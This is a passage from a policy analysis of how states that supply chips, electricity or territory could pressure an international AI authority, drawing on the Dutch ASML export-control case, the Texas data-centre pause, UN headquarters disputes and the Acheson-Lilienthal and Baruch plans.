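Some of the authority's chips would still fail. At first it could keep the rest running with parts from broken servers, but memory, power supplies and network cards fail too, so the supply of usable parts would shrink.

Suppose the world has 100 units of AI compute, the authority holds 80 of them, and it loses 10% of its chips a year. An 80% share is high but not absurd, since five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held around 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The 10% loss rate assumes that the authority keeps its chips well past the usual age, because an owner who replaced chips evenly over a life of 3 to 6 years would retire between 17% and 33% of them every year.

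After a year the authority has 72 units, and after two years 64.8. Its share of the world's chips would fall much faster, because its rivals would be buying more. According to a November 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year. If the world stock kept growing at that rate and every new chip went to somebody else, the world would have 260 units after a year and 676 after two. The authority's share would fall from 80% to 28%, and then to 10%.

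| Growth of the world stock per year | Authority's share after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (a sharp slowdown) | 48% | 29% |
| 2.6 times (the latest figure) | 28% | 10% |
| 3.3 times (the average since 2022, as of January 2026) | 22% | 6% |
| 4.6 times (capacity for running AI agents) | 16% | 3% |

The last row uses another measure from the same Epoch page. It includes raw speed as well as memory and communication between chips, which matter a great deal when AI systems carry out long tasks. New chips have improved faster by this measure, so an authority with old chips would fall behind sooner.

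New capacity added per quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant.

A falling share of the world's compute does not mean that some rival has overtaken the authority, because the rest could be divided among dozens of owners. But one rival that bought half of the new chips would have 85 units by the end of the first year, against the authority's 72. (Of the 260 units in the world, 90 are old chips that survived, which leaves 170 new ones.)

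The calculation is probably too harsh, because it assumes that the rivals have somewhere to put the chips. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told 80,000 Hours that building a large data centre realistically takes 18 to 24 months. If the authority owned most of the world's data centres, many of the new chips might go unused for a year or more.

### Whether rivals may buy

Now suppose the embargo covers everybody, and no one gets new AI chips. After five years the authority still has 59% of its original stock, or 47 units. If its rivals' chips wear out at the same rate, it still has 80% of the world's compute. Its compute could not grow, which would hinder any plan to train ever larger models, but its rivals would not be catching up.

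The effect of a chip embargo depends mostly on who else is still allowed to buy. While rivals are buying, the failure rate matters much less. If the authority lost 25% of its chips a year instead of 10%, its share after one year would be 23% instead of 28%. Under an embargo on everybody, the failure rate matters a lot, because at 25% a year the authority would have only 24% of its chips left after five years.

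The cost of an embargo to a supplier also depends on who else may buy its chips. A chipmaker that stops selling to the authority but still sells to the authority's rivals loses little, especially during a shortage. If it may sell to no one, it loses its most profitable business. An embargo on the authority alone is therefore the more worrying threat, because it would do the authority the most harm and is also the cheapest for suppliers to impose.

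Threatening to supply chips to the authority's rivals has a serious drawback for a state that joined the project for the sake of safety. Carrying out the threat would start the race that the project was meant to prevent. Under MacAskill's plan, selling freely to rivals that exceed the training limit would also break the treaty. A government that only wanted a larger share of the profits might accept these consequences. If the government feared uncontrolled AI, however, the other members would know that it was threatening to bring about the outcome it feared.

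An embargo on everybody would also be hard to keep up. Even if only a tenth of the usual output reached the rivals, the authority's share would drop to 67% after one year and 46% after two. Smuggling alone would probably not reach that scale. Trade data in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* are consistent with more than $3 billion of chips having been smuggled into China through Malaysia in 2024 and 2025. At the H100 price that Scher and colleagues give, that is fewer than 100,000 chips. The world's stock had passed the equivalent of 15 million H100s by January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

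The authority could also try smuggling, but it would get too few chips to replace the ones it lost. If it owned 80% of those 15 million chips and lost 10% of its own each year, it would need 1.2 million replacements annually. Smuggling on the Malaysian scale would supply about 4% of that.

### Engineers, spare parts and remote shutdown

Refusing to service the chipmaking machines would disrupt chip production more than refusing to deliver new ones. If ASML delivered no more EUV machines, TSMC could keep producing with those it has, but they need constant care, and ASML stations its own engineers beside them. Some of the work, such as replacing the wiring around the nozzle of the light source, can't be automated, and engineers learn it only by doing it. Dylan considers this knowledge as much ASML's product as the machine itself.

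The damage would still take time to reach the authority. TSMC would not produce fewer wafers until machines failed, and wafers already in the fab would take months to finish. After packaging and assembly, the authority would receive fewer new chips than it had ordered. Its holdout time would be the time the fab could keep up production without the engineers, plus the months needed to finish wafers in progress, plus the time the authority could manage with the chips it already had.

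Negele and colleagues mention that Europe could withhold on-site maintenance from TSMC in a dispute with the United States. They stress that this is an extreme scenario and not a recommendation.

Press reports in 2024, based on unnamed sources, described a faster method, in which ASML and TSMC could supposedly disable the EUV machines in Taiwan remotely if China invaded. If this is true, it would shorten only the first stage of the delay, because disabling an EUV machine does not affect chips already in a data centre. It would also stop production for all of TSMC's customers at once. Such a switch is plausible as a last resort against an invader, but much less so as a way to bargain with a project that the Netherlands partly owns.

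### The foreign direct product rule

The United States can control much more of the supply chain than the table of home states suggests. Its export law covers goods that leave American territory and many that never enter it. Under the de minimis rule, a product made abroad needs an American licence if American parts make up more than a set share of its value, and for some products the government has set that share at zero. The foreign direct product rule can apply even to foreign goods with no American parts, if they are the "direct product" of specified American technology or software, or come from equipment derived from such technology.

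Most chipmaking machines contain American chips or depend on American tools, so Negele and colleagues conclude that the rule brings the vast majority of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment under American control, wherever companies make them. The US government has also used the rule to get allies to adopt equivalent controls, by offering exemptions to those that do.

If Washington named an AI authority as a forbidden customer, TSMC would need an American licence to make chips for it, and SK Hynix would need one to supply the memory. An authority without the United States would therefore need American permission at almost every step, even if Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands all belonged to it. Leicht estimates that a group of middle powers (countries other than the United States and China with some weight in AI) would need about $500 billion over four years to build a frontier model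 together. He gives the project's vulnerability to American coercion as one reason no finance ministry would pay.

However, the American government can use the rule only to stop a Dutch or Korean company from selling, not to make it sell. If the Netherlands stopped supplying an authority led by the United States, Washington could punish ASML by cutting it off from American parts, but ASML would then produce fewer machines and the authority would be no better off.

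### What happened when Washington pressed the Dutch

From 2022 to 2024 the United States wanted the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling its immersion machines to China. These are an older type that prints with deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light and can make chips down to about 7 nanometres. China had been unable to buy the newer EUV machines since 2019. Dylan has studied the US-Dutch talks to find out whether owning a chokepoint gives a middle power any leverage over the United States.

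Dylan chose ASML as the case because it should be the best chokepoint any such country has. It has no substitute in EUV, copying it would be enormously expensive for competitors, and engineers have found no way around it. If the Netherlands got no leverage from ASML, countries in weaker positions should expect none either. Dylan spent a few weeks on research and on interviews with senior former American and Dutch officials, then coded their answers, for example on whether the Dutch would have imposed controls at the same time without American pressure.

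| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States restricts exports of 11 types of its own chipmaking equipment and urges allies to do the same |
| January 2023 | President Biden raises the issue with Prime Minister Rutte, and the two governments reach an unpublished deal |
| June 2023 | The Netherlands requires licences for ASML's most advanced immersion machines |
| September 2023 | The Dutch government grants licences that let ASML go on shipping to China until January 2024 |
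| October 2023 | The United States claims jurisdiction over some less advanced immersion machines by setting the de minimis share at zero |
| January 2024 | The Dutch government revokes licences for two of the most advanced models |
| September 2024 | The Netherlands adopts matching controls, and the American claim to jurisdiction lapses |
| December 2024 | The United States uses the foreign direct product rule to control the re-export of ASML machines from third countries |

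The Dutch gave up valuable business by restricting ASML's exports to China. In 2024, China accounted for 70% of ASML's immersion lithography sales, and the company spent €16 billion on suppliers, mostly in the Netherlands and the rest of the EU. One former American official said that the Netherlands acted "because the United States was forcing them to".

There is some evidence that the Dutch had influence. The American controls of October 2022 hurt American firms first, above all Lam Research. They also addressed a Dutch complaint that American etching and deposition machines were helping China to manage without EUV. Alan Estevez, the official in charge of export controls, publicly called the controls a "down payment". The Dutch controls then came slowly, which left ASML time to sell to China. Reports put its shipments there at 21 DUV machines in October 2023 and 16 in November, and China's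 share of its immersion sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 45% in 2023. The American claim to jurisdiction also helped the Dutch, who could tell Beijing that Washington had forced them.

Dylan thinks most of this is weaker than it looks. The United States would not have imposed the October 2022 controls unless it expected them to slow Chinese chipmaking. The two sides had agreed the timetable of the January deal in advance. American officials protested when they learned how many machines ASML was shipping. The Dutch government was also surprised by the number and soon revoked licences. According to one American official, ASML's chief executive reacted to the criticism by blaming the Dutch government. A chokepoint is less useful to a state if the company that owns it has different aims.

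The United States could have used the foreign direct product rule from the start. One official called it a "pistol on the table", and another said it would have been very easy to use. When Dylan asked former American officials why they had waited, they mentioned a worry that allies would design American parts out of their products, but above all they cited the value that the Biden administration placed on its alliances. None mentioned the risk that the Dutch would retaliate by using ASML against the United States. Several thought in hindsight that they should have pushed harder.

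Dylan attributes this to ASML's dependence on the United States. The company makes EUV machines under a licence that originated in US Department of Energy research. After Congress cut the funding in 1996, Intel organised a consortium to continue the work. ASML joined, but trade tensions kept out its Japanese competitors, Nikon and Canon. ASML also depends on Cymer's light sources from San Diego, a large research site in Connecticut and inspection tools from San Jose. If the Dutch stopped deliveries, Washington could ruin ASML in return and then put pressure on the Netherlands through finance or defence, where the country also depends on the United States.

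From this Dylan derives three conditions that a middle power must meet to have real leverage:

- It controls something that the leading powers can't easily replace.
- Losing it would cost the leading power more than it would cost the middle power.
- The middle power can withstand retaliation, in the same industry or elsewhere, for as long as the dispute lasts.

The third condition usefully adds to the test in the previous section, which counts retaliation as a loss but leaves out whether a government could survive it long enough to get its way. The comparison of losses seems too strict, however, because a state might rationally accept the larger loss if it cared much more about the outcome. Stopping a dangerous training run could be worth more to the Netherlands than all of ASML's profits, while the United States might see the delay as a nuisance.

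### How far the Dutch case applies

The study previews a forthcoming paper and covers one negotiation. It relies on a small group of former officials, who had reason to remember their decisions as principled. Its main result is that the officials did not give a particular answer, but a fear may shape policy without anyone naming it. An official who spoke of preserving alliances may have been thinking partly of how useful the Dutch were because of ASML. The worry that allies would design out American parts is itself a worry about losing influence over them. These officials also served a president who avoided coercing allies, so they may have had little reason to imagine an ally that felt cornered.

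ASML was the most likely case for leverage to succeed only in the sense that it is the hardest company to replace. The Netherlands is a small country that relies on American protection, and ASML, its main asset, uses a great deal of American technology. The failure of Dutch leverage is therefore weak evidence of what would happen with a supplier that could better withstand retaliation, or with several suppliers acting together.

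The biggest difference is that in 2023 the United States wanted ASML to stop selling to China, and it could bring that about without Dutch consent by extending its own export law. In a dispute over an AI authority, the Dutch would be threatening to stop selling to a project in which the United States took part, and Washington would need the sales to continue. The United States could then use the foreign direct product rule only to punish the Dutch, so the Netherlands would have more bargaining power than it had in 2023.

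The threat of Dutch retaliation might still not be strong enough. When Dylan asked about this kind of threat, one interviewee found the idea "sort of hard to imagine". Negele and colleagues reach a similar view for Europe as a whole, citing ASML's reliance on American technology and Europe's reliance on the United States for security, energy and cloud services. They add that the EU can't act quickly as one because export controls remain mostly a national matter. The Dutch government has been more willing to take risks with China, as when it intervened at the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia in 2025, but it depends far more on the United States.

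Leicht is more optimistic about the value of such positions. He thinks a country that controls a bottleneck in the AI supply chain gains a lasting economic asset and "some minimal mutual dependency" with the United States. This is compatible with Dylan's result because these benefits fall well short of a veto. A supplier may be invited into the project, win contracts and have its objections heard, but still be unable to stop the project from doing something it opposes.

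The Dutch case also suggests that supplier states would find it harder to press Washington into accepting an international project than MacAskill hopes, because none of the former American officials cited such a threat when they explained how hard they had pushed. His point that Washington would be giving up little may still hold, since a government may grant a small request even from a country it does not fear.

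## Electricity

A chip embargo would take months to hurt an AI authority, but a power cut would stop an unprotected data centre in well under a second, because servers store only enough charge to cover a very brief interruption. Most data centres have batteries that carry the load for 5 to 15 minutes while diesel generators start up. The generators then run until the fuel on site is gone, usually after half a day to three days.

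Refuelling diesel generators would be difficult at the scale of an AI site. Generating one gigawatt takes roughly 6 million litres of diesel a day, or about 200 road tankers, and a host state that had cut the power could also turn back the tankers. Some owners may not buy enough generators for the whole load, because a training run saves its progress at regular checkpoints and can resume after an outage. That is sensible if the danger is a storm that passes in a few days, but a government could keep the power off for as long as it liked.

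The biggest sites already need as much electricity as a large city. San Diego uses about 800 megawatts (MW) on average. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, first in November, with about 1,037 MW for its computing hardware. Colossus 2 follows with about 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with about 824 MW. With cooling, New Carlisle may need more than 1,200 MW at its peak. Epoch AI estimates these figures from satellite images, permits and cooling equipment, and thinks about 80% of them are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Microsoft's site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028.

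### Who can cut the supply

Grid operators can disconnect customers to prevent a wider blackout, which engineers call load shedding. Under the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025), utilities must be able to curtail most big sites that connect after 2025, and must install any equipment needed to do so before the site joins the grid. New customers above 75 MW must also disclose backup generators that could cover at least half of their demand. The utility passes this information to the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid. Under such rules, the host would have a fair idea of how long the authority could run without grid power in a dispute.

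The federal government can also intervene in an emergency. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Department of Energy order almost any temporary change to how the American electricity system runs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act*. During a heatwave in July 2026, the department authorised PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC, to make data centres run their backup generators as a last resort before other customers lost power. PJM nearly had to do so on the evening of 2 July, according to the department's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026). Such an order would use up the diesel that an authority had stored for its own protection. The PJM order exempts generators that serve hospitals, defence sites and other critical users, so an authority might try to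 negotiate an exemption.

Government powers to restrict electricity exist for shortages, and a court might stop a government that used them to win a dispute about AI. To cut off one customer for political reasons, a host would probably need a new law or sanctions like those on the International Criminal Court. A treaty could make this harder, though it couldn't restore the power if the host cut it off anyway. The 1947 agreement on the United Nations headquarters commits American authorities to use their powers to keep the UN supplied with electricity on equitable terms, and to treat its needs as equally important to those of essential government agencies if the supply is interrupted.

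States that host none of the authority's sites could also cut its power, if the power stations run on imported fuel. In April 2022 Russia's Gazprom stopped deliveries to Poland and Bulgaria after they refused to pay in roubles, and by September no gas was flowing through Nord Stream, its main pipeline to Germany. A state that a pipeline crosses can also stop deliveries, as Ukraine did on 1 January 2025 when it ended the transit of Russian gas to Europe by letting the contract expire.

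### The Texas pause

On 3 August 2026 the governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, ordered an audit of every data centre that had applied to join the ERCOT grid. ERCOT had requests for over 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record peak demand, and about 90% of it was for data centres, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). ERCOT suspended its first group study of large power users the same day. According to The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, it also stopped approving the final switch-on of data centres and crypto mines of 75 MW or more, so a finished building full of chips could not start operating. Linklaters' *Texas hits pause on new data center grid connections* notes that the order did not affect data centres already in operation.

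At first, a developer could apparently avoid the pause by generating its own power. The National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) said the order might not cover sites that never connect to ERCOT, or the roughly 50 counties outside its region. This exemption lasted seven weeks. On 21 September Abbott told the state's environmental regulator, whose permission companies need to burn gas for their own power, to stop issuing permits for any data centre project. The National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Orders TCEQ to Pause All Permit Issuance* (2026) says this included sites with no grid connection, unless they already had their air permits.

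Two watchdog groups counted 35 permitting actions during the pause, in the weeks after the order, according to Baddour (2026), *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*. The regulator maintained that it was complying, but it later suspended permits and shut down its automated filing system, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. On 3 November Abbott lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused until legislators passed new laws. Environmental permits resumed on 16 November. As of 28 November, there was no public sign that ERCOT had lifted the pause on grid connections.

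The audit also gave the state information about the projects, a small example of Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect. About 95% of the projects answered questions about their expected electricity use, their on-site generation and who controls it. ERCOT asked them to make their answers public, but only six of more than 400 had agreed by 3 December, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026).

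Abbott was responding to worries about the grid, water and neighbours in an election year. An AI authority with sites in Texas could therefore have lost months of growth to a governor who had no dispute with it. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a one-year delay costs a typical 100 MW American data centre about $550 million over its lifetime, compared with $441 million if the price of electricity doubled. At the same rate, a one-year delay to a gigawatt site would cost the authority $5.5 billion. But a host that only blocks new connections cannot quickly stop a training run at an existing site, so its leverage depends on the authority caring enough about next year's growth to make a concession now.

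### CERN's early shutdown in 2022

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, belongs to more than 20 states and has its accelerators under the border between France and Switzerland. The accelerators draw nearly 200 MW when all are running, about a fifth of what New Carlisle's computers can use. Most of the power comes from the French grid, with a smaller Swiss line as backup.

In the autumn of 2022, Europe was short of Russian gas and about half of France's nuclear reactors were shut down for maintenance and repairs. CERN decided to begin its winter shutdown on 28 November, two weeks early, and to run its accelerators 20% less in 2023. It also worked out with its French electricity supplier, EDF, how to cut its consumption in stages if the grid came under strain.

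The episode is poor evidence about coercion, because nobody was trying to change CERN's decisions about physics and high prices gave it its own reason to save electricity. It is better evidence that an international body shares its hosts' shortages even when relations are good. CERN also lost little by agreeing, since no rival laboratory was going to overtake it in those two weeks. An AI authority in a race would find the same request much harder to accept.

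### Generating power on site

According to Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), the largest proposed data centers are AI campuses of several gigawatts that would generate their own power off the grid. How independent this would make them depends on the fuel.

A one-gigawatt gas plant produces 24 gigawatt-hours (86.4 terajoules) of electricity a day. At 50% efficiency, it must burn gas containing twice that much energy, which is about 4.5 million cubic metres at 38 megajoules per cubic metre. Simpler turbines are quicker to install but may reach only 35% efficiency, which would raise the requirement to 6.5 million. This much gas is hard to store. Liquefying it shrinks it about 600-fold, but even a very large tank, holding 180,000 cubic metres of liquid, would supply the more efficient plant for only about 24 days. A site that switched from the grid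 to its own gas plant could therefore be shut down by whoever controls the pipeline instead of by the grid operator, and in a gas-producing host such as Texas the same government may control both the pipeline and the grid.

A nuclear reactor can run for much longer without fuel deliveries. It is refuelled every 18 to 24 months, with about a third of its fuel replaced each time. If the supplier stopped deliveries halfway through this cycle, the authority would have 9 to 12 months of fuel left. Fresh fuel for another cycle weighs only a few dozen tonnes, so the authority could store several years' worth. It would still depend on the grid operator, because the reactor's safety systems rely on outside power. American operating rules normally require a reactor to shut down within about a day of losing all its outside power lines. The host state's nuclear regulator could also suspend the reactor's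 licence.

Solar panels need no fuel. If they produce a quarter of their maximum output on average over the year (a capacity factor of 25%), one gigawatt of steady power takes 4 GW of panels, or nearly 4.5 GW allowing for storage losses. The site would also need about 16 gigawatt-hours of batteries to get through 16 hours without much sun, and roughly 100 square kilometres of land. A capacity factor of 25% is realistic only in sunny places, and even there the authority would need more panels or another source of power to get through a cloudy week in winter, or would have to compute less.

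| Source for one gigawatt | Holdout time after deliveries stop | Who could still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, with diesel backup | Half a day to three days | Grid operator, and whoever controls the roads |
| Gas from a pipeline | Hours, or about 24 days with a very large tank of liquefied gas | Gas exporter, pipeline states, host |
| Nuclear reactor | Up to 18 to 24 months, and longer with stored fuel | Nuclear regulator, grid operator, fuel makers |
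| Solar panels and batteries | Years, until the equipment wears out | Host, through its control of the land |

The methods that would let the authority hold out longest also take the longest to build or take up the most space. Unless it moved into orbit, the authority would have to put its generators on some state's territory, where the host could seize them along with the chips.

### What a power cut would cost the host

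Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a fully running 100 MW site with Nvidia's Blackwell chips earns nearly $200 million a month at current prices. At that rate, a gigawatt site would earn about $2 billion a month, and each day without power would cost the authority around $65 million.

The host would lose far less than the authority. A gigawatt site uses 730 gigawatt-hours a month, which would cost about $50 million at an assumed price of $70 per megawatt-hour. The host might also own a share of the project. In MacAskill's plan, the smaller founders' stakes average just under 2%. Even if the authority had no costs and paid out everything it earned, such a founder would give up less than $40 million a month. Together, the host's monthly losses would be perhaps $90 million, compared with $2 billion for the authority. Lost taxes would add to the host's losses, but probably not enough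 to close the gap. The United States, with a 52% stake, would lose over $1 billion a month in income alone.

Losing access to the AI could matter more to the host than any of this, especially once its companies and public services depend on it. But a power cut would not automatically end that access, because the authority could serve the country's users from data centres abroad. They would lose access only if the authority decided to retaliate or had too little computing power left. Switching off a customer over a political disagreement would also damage the host's reputation with other data centre owners, some of whom would build their next site elsewhere.

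Electricity has another advantage as a threat, because a host can cut the power for an afternoon and restore it the same evening, whereas chipmakers can't quickly make up for wafers they never started. A brief outage does the host little harm, so the threat is believable. It also does fairly little harm to the authority, which loses the work since the last checkpoint and the time it takes to restart. To extract a large concession, the host would have to keep the power off for weeks, by which time the authority might have moved the work elsewhere.

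### How much spare capacity would protect the authority

Building a replacement site would take years. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the time from project approval to running chips at about 24 months in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Holdout time is measured in days, so by the earlier test a power cut would be effective unless the authority already has spare machines in another country.

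*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) rates batch jobs as the easiest kind of AI work to move between sites, because they can wait. Inference (running a finished model for users) comes next, because it has to stay fairly close to its users. Training is the hardest to move, because thousands of chips have to work in step. A 10-terabyte checkpoint would cross a 100-gigabit line in about 13 minutes, but the training run could continue only at a site with enough free chips.

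If *n* hosts share the work equally and one drops out, the others can take over its share only if each has 1/(*n* − 1) more capacity than it normally uses.

| Equal hosts | Extra capacity needed at each remaining site to survive losing one | To survive losing two at once |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 200% |
| 5 | 25% | 67% |
| 10 | 11% | 25% |

For an authority with five hosts and 5 GW of work, 25% spare capacity is another 1.25 GW. At the earlier estimate of $22 billion per gigawatt, the chips alone would cost about $27 billion. The authority could run batch work on them and stop it whenever it lost a site, so the real cost of the reserve would be the value of the postponed jobs.

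Spare capacity protects the largest training runs less well. If only one site is big enough for a run, free machines in four other countries can't replace it unless engineers can split the run between them. Spreading the sites weakens every host's leverage but makes the largest runs harder, which is another reason to keep the clusters in one country, as Belfield prefers.

Under MacAskill's siting rule, with half of the compute in the United States, the other founders would need 100% extra capacity to replace it. If the eight others shared the remaining half equally, each would host about 6% of the total, and the remaining sites would need 7% extra capacity to replace any one of them. The Netherlands or Japan would therefore have little leverage if it threatened to switch off its site, but the other founders would find the same threat from the United States very hard to withstand.

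## Sites on member-state territory

A host state can stop work at a data centre by cutting its power, but the authority still holds the machines. The host could also send in police to seize the building. How much it would gain depends on what the authority keeps there and how the other members could respond.

### What a headquarters agreement gives

A headquarters agreement is a treaty between an international organisation and the state where it has its offices. Under the UN's 1947 agreement with the United States, the headquarters district in New York is inviolable, so American police, soldiers and court officers may not enter on official business without the Secretary-General's consent. A 1946 convention gives the UN immunity from lawsuits and exempts it from direct taxes and customs duties. It also protects UN archives and forbids governments to search, requisition or confiscate UN property.

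These privileges would be worth more to an AI authority than to an organisation that mainly owns offices. A 10% import duty on the chips for a one-gigawatt site would cost about $2.2 billion. Protected archives would also let the authority lawfully refuse orders like the subpoenas the US Treasury used to obtain SWIFT's records.

The privileges would cover the authority's own property, but under Forethought's plan the project would hire one or more companies to develop the AI. Their offices and engineers would remain under the host's ordinary law unless the treaty extended the privileges to them. If it did not, a host that wanted the models could serve an order on the contractor without entering the authority's premises.

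### Legal and physical possession

A headquarters agreement gives an organisation legal possession of its site, a recognised right to occupy it and exclude others, but not the physical ability to keep them out. The UN has its own security officers but relies on the host's police to protect it from outsiders, and its officers could not keep out the host itself. The authority would be in the same position unless it moved to sea or into orbit.

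On 8 December 2025 Israeli police and city officials entered the East Jerusalem compound of UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees. The agency said they took furniture and computer equipment and replaced the UN flag with an Israeli one. Israel had banned the agency from operating in East Jerusalem, and the city claimed unpaid property tax, from which the UN considers itself exempt. The Secretary-General protested that the compound was still inviolable UN premises, but in January 2026 Israeli bulldozers began demolishing buildings there. Israel is an unusual host because the UN does not recognise its claim to East Jerusalem, and the agency's staff had already left, but the UN's legal rights still did not stop the police.

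Legal protection works better when the host's own courts enforce it. In 1987 the US Congress passed a law to close the Palestine Liberation Organization's observer office at the UN. The International Court of Justice advised in April 1988 that the UN headquarters agreement required the United States to take the dispute to arbitration. In June a federal judge in New York ruled that the law did not override the agreement, and the government did not appeal. But the State Department had never been keen on closing the office, so the government gave up little by accepting the ruling. A court order would protect an AI authority less well if the government thought that control of advanced AI was at stake.

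### Refused visas

A host can also obstruct an organisation without entering its premises. The UN General Assembly was due to debate the question of Palestine in New York at the end of 1988, and the Palestinian leader, Yasser Arafat, applied for a US visa to address it. The American secretary of state, George Shultz, refused the visa on 26 November, citing terrorism. The UN's legal counsel concluded that the refusal violated the headquarters agreement, which forbids the United States to impede the travel of people whom the UN has invited. The United States relied on a security reservation that Congress had attached to the agreement, and did not reverse its decision. On 2 December the Assembly voted by 154 to 2 to hold the debate in Geneva, where Arafat spoke on 13 December.

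In August 2025, a few weeks before the Assembly's annual meeting of world leaders, the State Department again refused or revoked the visas of Palestinian officials, including President Mahmoud Abbas. This time the Assembly stayed in New York and voted 145 to 5 to let Abbas speak by video.

The United States faced few consequences for either refusal, and the UN lost little because it could easily work around them. The Assembly needed only a hall, and the UN already had a large one in Geneva, so replacing the venue took 17 days. The International Criminal Court's members could move their 2026 assembly to The Hague for the same reason. Unless it had spare machines elsewhere, an authority that lost a data centre would have to build another, which would take two years or more.

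### One machine in two countries

CERN made an agreement with Switzerland in 1955 and another with France in the 1960s, when it extended its site across the border. Most of the 27-kilometre tunnel of its largest accelerator is under France, and its headquarters are in Switzerland. A host that seized its part could stop the other from running the accelerator but could not run it alone.

If a training run depended on data centres in two countries, neither government could take over the run by seizing its own site, but either could halt it. That would suit an authority that worried more about a takeover than about delay. CERN also depends on two host countries, but its record offers little guidance on how often hosts would halt a run, because neither France nor Switzerland has had a strong reason to stop a physics experiment.

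### Embassies for servers

Governments have already extended diplomatic protection to computers. In June 2017 Estonia signed a treaty with Luxembourg that lets it keep copies of its most important registers, such as those of its population and land, in a government-owned data centre there. Estonia wanted to keep its state running if an invasion or cyberattack destroyed the servers at home. Luxembourg's officials may not enter Estonia's server room without permission, and they may not search or seize the equipment. The two governments needed a new treaty because the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations protects diplomatic missions and does not clearly cover a room with no diplomats in it. Monaco later made a similar arrangement with Luxembourg.

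These "data embassies" are the closest legal model for an authority's data centres, but their hosts have never had much reason to violate them. Luxembourg would gain almost nothing from a copy of the Estonian land register. A state hosting the world's most capable AI models would have a much stronger motive to break the treaty, but would be under the same legal duty and face no greater physical obstacle.

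### The nuclear planners' answer

In 1946 a group of American consultants planned for the possibility that host countries would break their agreements. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own and run the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry everywhere: uranium and thorium mines, plants that make bomb material, and research on nuclear explosives. Governments and companies could do safer work, such as running small research reactors, under licence. The consultants included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and were chaired by David Lilienthal, the head of a federal power agency. They wrote for a State Department committee under Dean Acheson, so their work became known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

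The 1946 Acheson–Lilienthal Report argued that a simple ban on atomic weapons was unrealistic and that inspectors could not enforce one while rival governments ran the dangerous plants. If an international authority ran the plants itself, cheating would be easier to recognise, because any government found operating one would be breaking the rules, whatever its stated purpose.

The plants would have to be on some country's territory. At that time the main ones, Hanford and Oak Ridge, were in the United States, as was the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. Other countries could only trust American intentions or start secret programmes of their own. The consultants considered placing a UN guard at each plant but thought it could be "little more than a token" against the host's army.

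The 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed that the charter of an international atomic authority should fix where its plants and stockpiles would be located, to keep a strategic balance among nations. If one state seized the plants on its territory, the others would have similar plants on theirs, and "the act of seizure need not place them at a disadvantage". A host could still seize a plant but would have little reason to.

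Other precautions would slow down a state that attempted a seizure anyway. The authority would design its plants to be as hard as possible to misuse and keep its stockpiles as small as good engineering allowed. Where it could, it would also "denature" its nuclear material, making it unsuitable for bombs. The consultants estimated that after a seizure a state would need a year or more to make enough weapons to affect a war. Everyone would see the seizure, so other governments could use that time to prepare.

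The strategic balance would take priority over economics in deciding which countries hosted the plants that made bomb material. These plants would also produce a great deal of energy, which countries short of coal or water power would want. A host country could choose the site within its borders and would receive the electricity for its own use. Safer power plants could go to the countries that bid the most.

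This balance would take years to reach. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposes that, during the transition, the authority first take control of raw materials around the world while the American plants stay where they are. If the plan broke down in those years, the United States would be ahead. The report presents this as a reassurance to Americans, but other governments could see it as a reason to reject the plan.

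### What Baruch changed, and why the plan failed

The financier Bernard Baruch presented the American proposal to a UN commission on 14 June 1946. *The Baruch Plan* (1946) kept the idea of spreading dangerous plants and stockpiles around the world, but put much more weight on punishment. It called for swift and certain penalties for offences such as seizing an authority plant, and would have barred permanent members of the Security Council from using their veto to protect an offender.

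Baruch thought that a state that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret. The consultants had considered a year's warning enough for other countries to react, but Baruch thought it too short for a debate in which one government could block action. He also said that the public had overestimated denaturing as a safety measure. He was right to be cautious, because 25 years later scientists still had not shown that it worked.

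Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones within three months, and then set up controls. The American plan would have let the United States keep its bombs until the controls worked. The Soviet Union also refused to give up its veto. It objected that an international owner would interfere in its internal affairs and that inspectors would give American commanders a map of its military targets.

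In December 1946 ten members of the commission approved a report based largely on the American proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union vetoed the plan in the Security Council in 1948, and the talks ended in November 1949, a few months after the first Soviet bomb test. The plan may never have had a chance. Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, paid close attention to the talks but did not necessarily think an agreement possible or desirable, according to the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*.

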